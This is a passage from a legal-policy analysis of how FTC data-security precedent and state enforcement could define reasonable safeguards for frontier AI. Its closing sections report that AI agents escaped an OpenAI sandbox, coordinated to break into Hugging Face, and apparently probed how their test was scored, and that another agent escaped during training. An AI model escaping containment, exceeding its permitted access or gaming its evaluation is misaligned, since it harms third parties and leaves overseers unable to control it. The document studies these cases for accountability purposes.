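Developers' assessments of their models are more useful for proving foreseeability than causation. A company that has publicly treated its model as able to help novices make known weapons would struggle to argue in court that it could not have foreseen that use. The assessment would not prove that the model helped a particular attacker, or that a better filter would have stopped the attacker.

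## Data-security enforcement as a precedent

A court deciding whether an AI safeguard is reasonable would find few AI rulings to consult but a long record of data-security enforcement. For more than twenty years, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, has taken action against companies that did not protect personal data with "reasonable" security. For most businesses, no federal rule lists the required protections. The FTC has defined "reasonable" case by case, and several states have written the term into their own laws.

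### Deception and unfairness

The FTC's authority comes from section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The law professor Daniel Solove notes that deception and unfairness are independent grounds for a case.

A company deceives customers if it says or omits something likely to mislead a reasonable customer about a matter that affects their choices. If a hotel's website promises encryption while the hotel stores card numbers in plain text, the FTC can sue without showing that anyone lost money. A company can reduce its legal risk by promising less, as it can under the rules on false statements in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act.

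Unfairness does not depend on a promise. Under 15 U.S.C. 45(n), which Congress added in 1994, the FTC must show all of the following:

- the practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves
- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury

Congress set these limits after the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) overreached. In 1978 the FTC tried to use its unfairness authority to ban all advertising directed at children, partly because it considered such advertising immoral. As Judge Gerald Tjoflat recounted in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), Congress refused to fund the agency, which shut down for several days. In 1980 the commissioners proposed the narrower test in a letter to two senators. New York's legislators could have used these conditions to define "unreasonable risk",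 which would have answered part of the complaint about the attorney general's discretion.

The last condition resembles Learned Hand's formula. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, called it a cost-benefit analysis in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015). A court weighs the likelihood and size of the harm at a given level of security against what stronger security would cost consumers. For a frontier model, that cost would include the legitimate questions a stricter filter blocks. Some negligence courts would ignore that cost.

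### A list of failings built from settlements

The FTC began bringing unfairness cases over weak data security in 2005, and nearly all of them have ended in settlement. Staff investigate, usually after a breach, and the commissioners then vote on a complaint that describes what the company failed to do. The company accepts a consent order, often lasting twenty years, without admitting that it broke the law, and the agency publishes the complaint and the order.

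The order matters because a first violation of section 5 usually brings no fine, while breaking an order can. In 2018 the maximum fine was $41,484 for each violation, or for each day of a continuing one. A failing that lasted a year could therefore have cost a company about $15 million, far more than the $1 million that SB 53 allows per violation.

The same failings recur across the FTC's complaints. The table compares the allegations against CardSystems, a card payment processor, with those against two companies that contested the complaints, the Wyndham hotel group and the medical laboratory LabMD.

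| Alleged failing | CardSystems (2006) | Wyndham (2012) | LabMD (2013) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak passwords | No strong passwords to keep hackers from taking over computers | One hotel system's user name and password were both "micros" | No rule on changing passwords or against reusing them |
| Known weaknesses left open | No simple, low-cost defenses against common attacks | One hotel's operating system had gone over three years without a security update | Operating systems that their makers no longer supported |
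| Too little monitoring | Too little effort to detect unauthorized access | No check for malicious software from an earlier attack | Nobody noticed an unauthorized file-sharing program |
| Too much access | Few limits on traffic between its computers and the internet | No firewalls at critical points in the network | Employees could reach data they did not need |

In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued that these settlements work much like common law, the body of rules that judges build up case by case. Lawyers who advise companies read each new complaint as they would a judge's ruling and tell clients to fix whatever the FTC has just criticized. The agency has also been fairly consistent, so its past complaints are a good guide to future ones.

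The main objection is that a settlement binds only the company that signs it. Justin Hurwitz argued in *Data Security and the FTC's UnCommon Law* (2016) that common law gets its quality from opposing parties arguing before a judge, which doesn't happen with a negotiated order. The FTC can also settle the next case on a different theory without explaining why.

Solove and Hartzog accurately describe how companies behave, but Hurwitz is right about the law. The complaints are also one-sided as guidance, because they identify practices the FTC considers inadequate, while the agency rarely publishes its reasons for finding a company's security good enough.

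### Three breaches at Wyndham

Wyndham licensed its name to about 90 independently owned hotels and linked their computers to its own network in Phoenix. In April 2008, hackers broke into one hotel's system and guessed passwords until they reached an administrator's account on Wyndham's network. They took unencrypted information on more than 500,000 accounts and sent it to an internet domain in Russia.

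Hackers attacked Wyndham again in March 2009 and took the card details of about 50,000 people from 39 hotels. According to the FTC, Wyndham did not notice for two months, until customers complained of fraudulent charges. It then found that the systems of more than thirty hotels contained the malicious software used in the first attack. Late that year, hackers broke in a third time and took the card details of about 69,000 customers from 28 hotels. Wyndham learned of this attack from a credit card company. The FTC estimated that the three attacks led to at least $10.6 million in fraud.

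The FTC sued Wyndham in 2012 for deception and unfairness. Wyndham asked the trial judge to dismiss the case and, when she refused, appealed on the unfairness claim. No trial had taken place, so the Third Circuit assumed the FTC's allegations were true.

Wyndham argued that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when criminals victimize the business itself. The judges could find no reason or authority for this argument. They wrote that a company can be liable for a foreseeable crime even if its own conduct was not the most direct cause of the harm. New York's highest court applied the same principle to the school with the unlocked laboratory.

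The company also warned that the FTC would next regulate the locks on hotel room doors and sue supermarkets that are slow to sweep up banana peels. The judges called this alarmist and replied that a supermarket would hardly deserve immunity if 619,000 customers had slipped on its peels.

### Fair notice and vague standards

Wyndham's more serious defense was that it had not received fair notice of what security the law required. Constitutional due process forbids the government to punish people without such notice. The Third Circuit said the amount of notice required depends on who interprets the law. If a court defers to an agency's interpretation, the company must be able to know that interpretation with "ascertainable certainty". If the court itself interprets a civil statute on economic activity, the defense succeeds only if the law is "so vague as to be no rule or standard at all".

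Wyndham wanted the stricter test, but it had argued seven times in the litigation that no FTC rule or decision on data security deserved deference. The Third Circuit held the company to that position and applied the weaker test. Section 45(n) easily passed because companies can see from its text that they should expect a cost-benefit analysis. The judges accepted that some cases would be close, but due process does not entitle a company to a law without them. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ended most judicial deference to agencies' readings of statutes, so the weaker test should now apply more often.

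The facts alleged also hurt Wyndham's case. The FTC accused the company of using no firewalls at critical points and no encryption for some customer files, rather than weak firewalls and weak encryption. After the second attack, at the latest, Wyndham should have realized that a court might find its security inadequate. An FTC guidebook from 2007 had advised against many of the same practices, and every allegation in the CardSystems complaint had a close counterpart in the complaint against Wyndham.

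The judges found the consent orders less helpful, calling them "of little use" for learning what the statute required. They also acknowledged that it may have been unfair to expect a company in 2008 to study FTC complaints. When they asked whether the agency had ever told the public to do so, its lawyer could offer no examples.

Wyndham settled in December 2015 and agreed to yearly audits of its card security. No court ever decided whether its practices had been unfair.

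A developer's vagueness challenge to SB 1047 or New York's deployment bar would probably have failed for similar reasons. A court would have interpreted either statute without deferring to the attorney general, so the weaker test would have applied. New York's legislators did not include an equivalent of section 45(n) for "unreasonable risk", but negligence law and the older safety statutes give the phrase enough meaning to count as a standard.

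The developer would have had two better arguments than Wyndham had. First, the Third Circuit required so little notice partly because the case involved no constitutional right beyond notice itself. If a court treated a model's output as protected speech, it would expect clearer wording from the legislature. Second, a developer whose biology filter failed against a trick that nobody had described could distinguish its case from Wyndham's, because it could fairly say that it had no warning. A developer that released a model with no biology filter could hardly make that argument.

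### LabMD and the order that said too little

LabMD tested patients' samples for cancer. In 2005, someone broke company policy by installing LimeWire, a program for sharing music and videos, on the billing manager's computer. It was probably the manager herself, who had set the program to share her documents folder. From July 2007 to May 2008, that folder held a 1,718-page file with the dates of birth, Social Security numbers and laboratory test codes of 9,300 people.

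Tiversa, a data-security company, downloaded the file in February 2008 and offered to sell LabMD its services. It falsely claimed that other people were searching for the file and that copies were spreading. LabMD removed LimeWire and declined the offer. In 2009, Tiversa arranged for the FTC to receive the file.

The FTC issued a complaint in 2013, but its in-house judge dismissed the case because the agency had not proved that the lapse had caused, or was likely to cause, substantial injury. The commissioners reversed him in 2016. According to the law firm Paul Hastings, they held that a practice can be unfair if the potential injury is large, even if the chance of it is low.

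That reading would matter a great deal for catastrophic harm, where the yearly chance may be 1 in 1,000 or less. But the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Atlanta, suspended the order later in 2016, doubting that "likely" could cover something with a low likelihood. Its final decision in 2018 left the question open, so an enforcer relying on section 45(n) against an AI developer would have to argue the point again.

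Judge Tjoflat, who wrote the 2018 decision, reasoned that the FTC must base its idea of unfairness on established law, and concluded that the agency had in effect taken its data-security standard from negligence law. He assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's carelessness was an unfair practice, but still struck down the order.

The order required LabMD to set up a security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information, with safeguards suited to its size and the sensitivity of its data. The National Law Review lists some of the required parts, including a risk assessment, vendor oversight and adjustments after testing. None of these requirements prohibited a specific practice.

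Tjoflat showed the problem by imagining an attempt to enforce the order. The FTC tells a judge that LabMD's program is unreasonable because it lacks a measure, x. Equally qualified experts for LabMD and the FTC disagree about whether a reasonable program needs x. The order does not mention x, so the judge cannot find a clear violation. If the judge orders LabMD to add x anyway, the FTC can return to ask for y, and then z, until the court is managing the company's data security. He held that an order must be specific because the penalties for violating it are severe.

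His ruling concerns remedies, so it leaves the reasonableness standard intact. A court can still decide that a company was careless last year and order it to pay, but it has more difficulty ordering the company to be reasonable from now on. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could not safely have asked for an injunction that repeated the statute's words about "appropriate safeguards" and would have had to name a measure, such as suspending any account after three blocked questions about pathogens.

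New York's deployment bar would have been easier to enforce in this respect, because an order not to release a named model is very specific. But if the developer later added a filter and asked the court to lift the order, the judge would have had to decide how much safer the model needed to be before it could be released.

### More specific orders and rules

Business Law Today's *The LabMD Case and the Evolving Concept of "Reasonable Security"* describes the FTC's earlier orders as based on risk and evolving industry standards rather than rules, and warns that the LabMD decision put them in doubt. A 2018 commentary on Mondaq suggests that the agency might respond with more detail.

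In January 2020 Andrew Smith, then the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote that the LabMD decision was one reason the agency had changed its data-security orders the year before. The new orders specified measures such as yearly staff training, access controls, encryption and systems for installing security updates. They also required more of the outside assessors who check compliance, and required a senior officer to certify compliance every year.

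Orders from 2025 follow this pattern. The FTC accused the web-hosting company GoDaddy of failing to track its equipment, install updates and monitor for attacks while advertising its security. The order requires a security program that includes multi-factor authentication. In December the agency announced a settlement with Illuminate Education, whose software schools use to track students. The FTC alleged that a hacker used the login of an employee who had left more than three years earlier to obtain data on about ten million students.

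That month the FTC also settled with Illusory Systems, the operator of a service for moving cryptocurrency, over a theft of about $186 million. The FTC alleged that Illusory had released poorly tested code and lacked technology that could have limited the losses. These allegations are the closest in the series to an AI safeguard case, because they concern a decision to release software and the lack of a way to contain a failure.

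An order can be simpler when the agency objects to only one practice. In January 2026 the FTC finalized an order barring General Motors for five years from giving drivers' location and driving data to consumer reporting agencies. A judge could easily tell whether the company had broken that ban. Most safeguard cases are not about a single act that a company can stop.

A rule gives notice to a whole industry before anything goes wrong. The FTC's Safeguards Rule covers financial businesses other than banks, such as mortgage brokers and tax preparers. The 2002 version required little more than a written security program suited to the company's size and the sensitivity of its data. The FTC amended it in 2021 to require encryption, multi-factor authentication, the disposal of old customer data and a named person in charge of the program. Companies that do not monitor their systems continuously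 must run a penetration test every year and scan for vulnerabilities every six months.

Even this list leaves some discretion. If encryption is not feasible, a company can use another protection that the person in charge approves in writing. The agency needed almost two decades of breaches and settlements to get from the general version to the detailed one.

### New York and California

New York's SHIELD Act of 2019 requires businesses that hold state residents' private information to maintain "reasonable safeguards". The law's examples include training employees, assessing risks in software design, and regularly testing key controls. A small business may adopt safeguards appropriate to its size and the sensitivity of its data. The attorney general enforces the law, and individuals cannot sue under it.

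In March 2025 Attorney General James sued the insurer National General and its parent, Allstate, under the act. National General's website gave car insurance quotes. According to the complaint, when a visitor entered someone's name and address, the site automatically filled in that person's full driver's license number. Attackers collected numbers this way in 2020, and the company took more than two months to notice. James alleges that the company then left a similar tool for insurance agents exposed, and that attackers used it too. The two incidents affected more than 165,000 New Yorkers.

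These are allegations, but the case is a useful comparison for AI because the attackers mostly used the website as designed, requesting information that the site then supplied. A model fails in the same way when it answers a dangerous question. The second incident also resembles a developer closing a loophole in its chatbot but leaving it open in the version it sells to businesses.

Since February 2026, New York's general consumer protection law has let the attorney general act against unfair practices under a test close to the federal one in section 45(n). The amended RAISE Act preserves other law, so the attorney general could try to use this power against a weak safeguard that the act does not reach. No court has considered such a claim, and the attorney general would face the same dispute as the FTC over low-probability harms.

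California law requires "reasonable security procedures and practices" for personal information. In February 2016 Kamala Harris, then the state's attorney general, published a report on 657 data breaches over four years. The report named 20 controls from the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit, as the minimum for any organization that holds personal information. The first control is to keep an inventory of the devices on the network. The report stated that failing to implement every control that applies "constitutes a lack of reasonable security".

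An attorney general's report does not bind a court, so a judge could find that a company with only 19 of the 20 controls had acted reasonably. The list was still more useful to companies than even a large set of consent orders, because companies could see in advance what the attorney general would look for. It set a minimum but did not create a safe harbor like Ohio's, so a company with all 20 controls could still have been careless in some other way.

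### How well the precedent fits frontier models

The data-security precedent applies most closely to protecting model weights. Someone trying to steal weights would look for the same default passwords, missing updates and unused accounts that appear in the FTC's complaints, and investigators who have examined a hotel chain's network could examine a developer's. Weights need stronger security because foreign intelligence services want them, but data-security laws already scale the required protection to the sensitivity of the information. For AI, the required protection should depend on what the model can do and much less on the size of the company, since a small laboratory could hold a dangerous model.

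The newer problem of containing a developer's own AI agents may develop in a similar way. According to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, Anthropic and OpenAI have each reported agents escaping test environments and carrying out cyberattacks. A few more such reports could produce a list of common failings, such as a test system with an open connection to the internet. Most of these incidents have also been small enough that developers can learn from them before the next one.

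The precedent fits worst for safeguards against misuse in mass-casualty attacks, because enforcers have no comparable record of failures and waiting for one could mean many deaths. Harris had 657 breaches to study, and the whole hotel industry could learn from Wyndham's first breach, where banks could refund most of the losses.

An enforcer could instead learn from less harmful events, such as when outside testers defeat a filter or a developer catches a user seeking help with a weapon. The state would hear about these events only if developers reported them, and the amended RAISE Act requires them to report very few events that have not yet hurt anyone.

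Experts have not agreed on a list of AI controls either. They could not now write the equivalent of California's 20 controls, because they do not know which combination of filters, monitoring and data removal is sufficient. Choi's list of worst practices would be easier to write. It might include releasing a model without testing its refusals against published jailbreaks, leaving a known bypass open for months, and ignoring an account that the filter has blocked dozens of times. Like the FTC's complaints, such a list would identify the worst developers but would be of little use in judging whether the best were good enough.

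Specialist staff are the strongest reason to copy the federal model. FTC investigators examine one company after another, so they can recognize failings that a jury would be seeing for the first time. The AI enforcement unit that James has announced could gain this experience, but more slowly, because it would oversee perhaps ten large developers, while the FTC has had thousands of companies it could investigate. Twenty-year orders would suit AI badly, because an order that names today's best filter could be obsolete within two years, and LabMD makes it risky to write "a reasonable filter" instead. A better order would name a specific measure and set a date on which the parties must return to court to revise it.

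### The FTC's inquiry into AI developers

The FTC opened its own inquiry into AI developers in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers the whole industry, including Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, a research group that both companies had used to analyze safety incidents. The incidents include a false homicide report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July.

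On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands of more than 50 pages each. The demands covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Curi reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). An FTC spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not confirm whether OpenAI was one of those companies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* suggests that the companies might have to testify before Congress, but this appears to be a mistake, since the FTC takes such testimony itself.

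By 4 November the FTC had announced no charges and no dates for the testimony. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on the day the FTC made its demand, and told investors that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

The requests suggest that the FTC is considering both deception and unfairness claims. Marketing materials would help it prove deception if a company had overstated its safeguards, and incident records would help it prove unfairness. The FTC has not publicly said which theory it will use. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* connects the inquiry with the agency's earlier cases on reasonable data security.

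FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that he would resist describing AI agents as autonomous actors that "break loose", according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*. He said logs had shown the agents carrying out instructions, and suggested that the developers who gave those instructions are responsible. He also suggested that the FTC could apply to AI developers the authority it has over companies that fail to disclose data breaches.

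Ferguson has been more skeptical of holding companies liable for misuse by their customers. In 2024 the FTC settled with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake product reviews. As Zweifel-Keegan recounts in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Ferguson dissented because unfairness requires proof of substantial injury that consumers cannot avoid. He argued that punishing the maker of a general-purpose tool for how others might use it stretched the law and could discourage innovation. The FTC set aside the Rytr order in December 2025, when he was chairman.

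These positions are compatible. An agent that breaks into another company's computers during a developer's own test causes a real injury through the developer's own activity, while the Rytr complaint relied on what customers might do. But a developer accused of having a weak biology filter would quote the dissent, because that case would also involve a general-purpose tool and a crime by someone else.

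The FTC could cite *FTC v. Neovi* (2010) in response. In that case, a federal appeals court in California upheld an unfairness finding against a website that let people create checks without properly confirming that they controlled the bank account. Fraudsters wrote the bad checks, but the company had built the tool and kept running it after many complaints. That evidence of repeated harm made the case much easier for the FTC than one about a pathogen filter that has not yet failed.

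## How an attorney general would investigate and prove a case

The FTC was already investigating OpenAI when California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company on 16 November 2026. His suit concerns a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. California has no law requiring reasonable safeguards for frontier models, so Bonta relied on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a much older claim against conduct that endangers a community. No court has ruled on his allegations, but the suit shows how a state tries to prove that a developer was careless.

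### How a case begins

Under SB 1047, a developer would have reported a safety incident directly to the attorney general. The RAISE Act as passed required developers to report to both the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. Under the amended act, developers report to DIGIT, which only has to "consider" forwarding a report. A developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury from an incident must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

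These duties work only if the developer recognizes and admits an incident. Employees may report it sooner. On 17 September, Attorney General Letitia James asked AI workers to report dangerous or potentially unlawful conduct (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* describes a confidential portal for their complaints. The amended RAISE Act does not protect whistleblowers, but section 740 of New York's Labor Law already protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety. SB 1047's whistleblower protections would have covered even unpaid safety advisers.

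The OpenAI case began when Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that fifteen other states demanded that the company preserve its records. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September.

### Subpoenas and internal records

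Neither state's attorney general has to sue before demanding documents. In California, sections 11180 to 11191 of the Government Code let the attorney general subpoena records and testimony during an investigation and ask a judge to enforce the demand. The California Supreme Court held in *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961) that the state does not need to accuse anyone first. The agency must have authority to make the inquiry, and its demand must be relevant and reasonably specific.

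In New York, section 63(12) of the Executive Law gives the attorney general subpoena power over businesses that may have engaged in repeated or persistent fraud or illegality. If a company challenges the subpoena, *Anheuser-Busch v. Abrams* (1988) requires the attorney general to show that she has authority, that the documents are relevant and that she has some basis for investigating. The illegality must be a violation of some other law, and the RAISE Act cannot be that law until it takes effect in January 2027.

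The earlier AI bills would have made part of this work unnecessary. Under SB 1047, Bonta could have obtained a developer's unredacted protocol and audit report on request. The RAISE Act as passed gave New York's attorney general similar access to the protocol. Both required developers to keep detailed test results, but neither gave the attorney general access to them on request, so either office would still have needed a subpoena for some of the best evidence.

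The company's protocol or framework shows what it promised. Test results and system logs show what the company knew about the danger and what its staff did. Records of the decision to release or test a model show who approved it and which safeguards they rejected. If managers turned down a filter because it would cost $4 million a year, the state can use that figure as the company's own estimate of the burden of that precaution.

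Internal objections can be powerful evidence, but courts should read them carefully because someone in a large company objects to almost every decision. An engineer's message that "this feels rushed" proves little, but a memo that identifies an open route to the internet and proposes a fix proves that the company was warned. Courts should also avoid treating dissent alone as proof of carelessness, because companies would then discourage employees from writing anything down.

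A company can withhold advice from its lawyers, including parts of a review those lawyers conducted after an incident, but it cannot withhold the underlying facts or logs just because it sent them to a lawyer.

Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. The California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) described it as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks. In a passage quoted by The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, he alleges that the company replied with "a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed his office several times. By suing, Bonta can also seek the records through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit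 in which each side must produce relevant evidence. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that this could lead to a fuller account of the incident, though a settlement before trial might keep much of it private.

### New York's AI enforcement unit

James announced her AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit on 17 November, the day after Bonta sued. It will lead her office's enforcement of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, develop policy proposals and give technical help to investigators elsewhere in the office. According to Crowell & Moring, the unit is part of the Economic Justice Division and will work with the office's internet and technology bureau. Its stated priorities include cybersecurity, online safety, data privacy and digital scams.

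Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports that the New York attorney general's office was still hiring attorneys for the unit in late November, and that the unit appears to be the first state enforcement team devoted entirely to AI. Its named priorities do not include mass-casualty harm, but staff who learn to read test logs in a cybersecurity case could use the same skill to investigate a biology filter. The unit will need engineers as well as lawyers for that work.

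### Experts, proof and the choice of judge or jury

A judge or jury cannot assess a safeguard from logs alone. The state would need an expert to explain how the safeguard failed, and probably another to estimate what a better one would have cost. Independent experts may be hard to find because much of the relevant experience is held by people who work at AI companies, and outside testers depend on those companies for access to unreleased models. Each side's lawyers would question the other side's experts about their ties to the companies.

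Judges can exclude experts whose opinions are too speculative. In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), the California Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of an expert who predicted that a small maker of dental implants would have become a market leader. An expert who multiplies several guesses to estimate the chance of a pandemic could face the same objection. New York judges ask whether experts in the field generally accept a new scientific method, a test that few ways of estimating catastrophic AI risk could pass. The state would do better to build its case on what an expert can demonstrate. For example, the expert could defeat the safeguard and then show that a $200,000 change blocks the attack.

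In either state, the attorney general generally has to meet the ordinary civil standard of proof. Whether a judge or a jury decides the case depends partly on what the attorney general asks for. In *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020), the California Supreme Court held that a judge, not a jury, decides a government suit for penalties and an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law. Ball's warning about untrained jurors setting AI safety standards therefore would not apply to that part of Bonta's case. A suit for damages under SB 1047 would probably have involved a jury, because juries traditionally decide damages. In New York, a party can usually demand a jury in a suit for money alone, but not when the state mainly wants a court order.

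### Orders before harm and penalties after it

The hardest case for an attorney general to win is a suit to stop a release before anyone is hurt. Suppose James learns on Monday that a developer will publish the weights of a dangerous model on Friday. She can point to no victim and may have no test results. The developer has most of the evidence and can show exactly how much money a delay will cost. If the judge waits for a full trial, other people will have copied the model before the court rules.

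California law makes it somewhat easier for the state to get an injunction. Under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), if a statute expressly provides for injunctions and the government will probably win, the judge presumes that the danger to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. SB 1047 expressly provided for injunctions. But a company can overcome the presumption by showing that an order would cause it grave or irreparable harm, and the judge must then compare the actual harms. A developer about to lose its lead to a rival could often show this. The state would also have to prove that it would probably win, which again requires estimating the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

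Proof of danger is much easier to find after a disaster, perhaps too easy, because people who know that something went wrong tend to think it was more predictable than it was. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this in 1995 by asking people whether a city should have taken a costly precaution against flooding. Three-quarters of those who judged the decision in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify it. A majority of those told that a flood had occurred found the city negligent.

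A court can reduce this effect by focusing on records from before the disaster. If three outside biologists tested a model and the developer fixed every problem they found, their reports show how the risk looked at the time. Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code also helps by barring the use of later safety improvements to prove earlier negligence. Bonta cannot argue that OpenAI was negligent in July merely because it built a more secure test system in August. He could still use the new system for another purpose, such as rebutting a claim that nothing better was possible.

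Bonta's suit falls between these extremes. He wants an injunction to prevent a future disaster, but he can point to an attack that has already happened.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, a test system isolated from the outside world, but they reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI reported the same month that the agents ran on several models, mainly a research model with reduced safeguards.

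Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July when it reconstructed the intrusion, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The intruders opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests. Hugging Face's investigators believed the agents were looking for solutions to the test, while METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how it was scored. No one has reported any injuries.

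### Whether the three texts would cover it

Applying the three AI texts to this attack is hypothetical. SB 1047 never became law, the duties in the RAISE Act as passed never took practical effect, and the amended act does not start until 2027. The comparison assumes that all three were in force in July and that the models met their size and cost thresholds.

| Question | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as passed | Amended RAISE Act |
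|---|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI have to safeguard the test? | Probably, under the general duty of care | Probably not, if it used the model only for testing | No, except as its own framework required |
| Did it have to report the attack? | Probably | Probably | Only if the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| Could the attorney general seek an injunction under the text? | Yes | Yes, for a violation | No |

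SB 1047's release duties and its ban on dangerous models did not apply to training or to "reasonable evaluation" of the model. OpenAI would say that it was running a test. Bonta could reply that testing a model's hacking skills in a sandbox it could escape is not reasonable evaluation. The wording gives him some support, since New York's legislators exempted evaluation without requiring it to be "reasonable". But the word may be there only to stop companies from labeling ordinary use as a test, and a judge might hesitate to treat every badly run test as a prohibited use.

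The general duty in clause (a)(8) to take reasonable care over other appropriate measures has no exception for evaluation. A developer had to meet it before training began, so Bonta would have to argue that a careful company plans secure tests before it trains a model that may be good at hacking. His case would be simpler under clause (a)(4) if OpenAI's protocol had promised an isolated sandbox, because that clause required the company to follow its protocol as written.

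Under clause (a)(8), Bonta would also have to connect the attack to critical harm. No one has reported losses anywhere near $500 million, but the duty concerned the risk of such losses. He would need evidence that agents like these could have disabled a hospital network or a power grid, and that OpenAI's controls would not have stopped them. To obtain a penalty, he would also have to show actual harm to property, a theft, or an imminent threat to public safety. The break-in might be enough to meet that requirement.

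The RAISE Act as passed excluded evaluating a frontier model from its definition of "deploy", so neither the safeguards clause nor the deployment bar would cover a model that OpenAI only tested. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that one of two models OpenAI was testing had not been released to the public, which implies that the other had and would fall outside the exemption. OpenAI would have needed a protocol for the released model, including tests of whether it could evade control. If employees used the unreleased model for ordinary work, that would also count as deployment.

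As passed, SB 1047 and the RAISE Act both required reports of incidents during testing. Both covered incidents in which a model acted on its own, outside a user's request, if the incident showed an increased risk of critical harm. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents when he sued. Some were probably too minor to require a report under either bill, but these requirements might have alerted the attorney general to the more serious ones before the state had to investigate.

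The amended act would probably have given the state less information. With no reported injuries and damage apparently far below $1 billion, the attack would count as a critical safety incident only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring. The act excludes deception during a test "designed to elicit this behavior", but that exclusion might not apply because OpenAI was testing hacking skills rather than deception. James would still have to prove both deception and a materially increased catastrophic risk, and an escape through a flaw would not be enough to prove deception.

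### SB 1047's considerations applied to OpenAI

If Bonta could show that the duty of care covered the test, a court would turn to SB 1047's four considerations. The public record contains only some of the evidence needed to assess each one.

| Consideration | What is known or alleged | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the protocol | Agents could reach the internet from the test system | The written plan for the test and any study of possible escape routes |
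| Whether OpenAI followed it | OpenAI admitted not monitoring agents in ways its researchers considered important | Whether the protocol required that monitoring and who decided against it |
| Comparison with other developers | Anthropic and Meta have also reported break-ins by their systems | Their protocols and how often their agents escape |
| Quality and rigor of risk management | OpenAI published detailed reports afterwards, but Bonta alleges that it missed earlier warning signs | Staff warnings from before July and details of the 80 losses of control |

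The monitoring admission, reported in KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), is the state's best evidence. If the protocol required the monitoring, OpenAI did not follow it. If the protocol left it out, the company did not take a precaution its own experts had identified. OpenAI might have had a good reason, such as monitoring software that did not yet work, but only internal records would show that.

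The comparison with rivals is less useful. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit singles out his company over a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified. That could show that OpenAI was no worse than its competitors, but under the rule from the tugboat case, a whole industry can be careless. The 80 escapes are also hard to interpret without the number of tests. They would suggest a badly designed sandbox if they came from a thousand runs, but might not if they came from ten million.

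Foreseeability would be the main dispute. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. OpenAI could quote Hugging Face's own chief executive, Clément Delangue, who called the episode "very weird and unprecedented". Bonta has the better argument on the escape, since a company that tests whether models can exploit unknown flaws should expect them to find some, perhaps in the sandbox. The cooperation among hundreds of agents was harder to predict, and it may have made the attack much worse.

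A later incident gives Bonta a stronger negligence argument. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, another agent allegedly escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's systems detected the escape within minutes, but that the run continued for about two more hours until human reviewers stopped it. By then, the company knew what an escaped agent could do. Stopping a run automatically loses some computing time, especially if the alarm is false, but that is a small burden compared with another break-in. A court could well find the delay careless, yet still decide that contacting a chatbot did not show an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

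### Claims under current law

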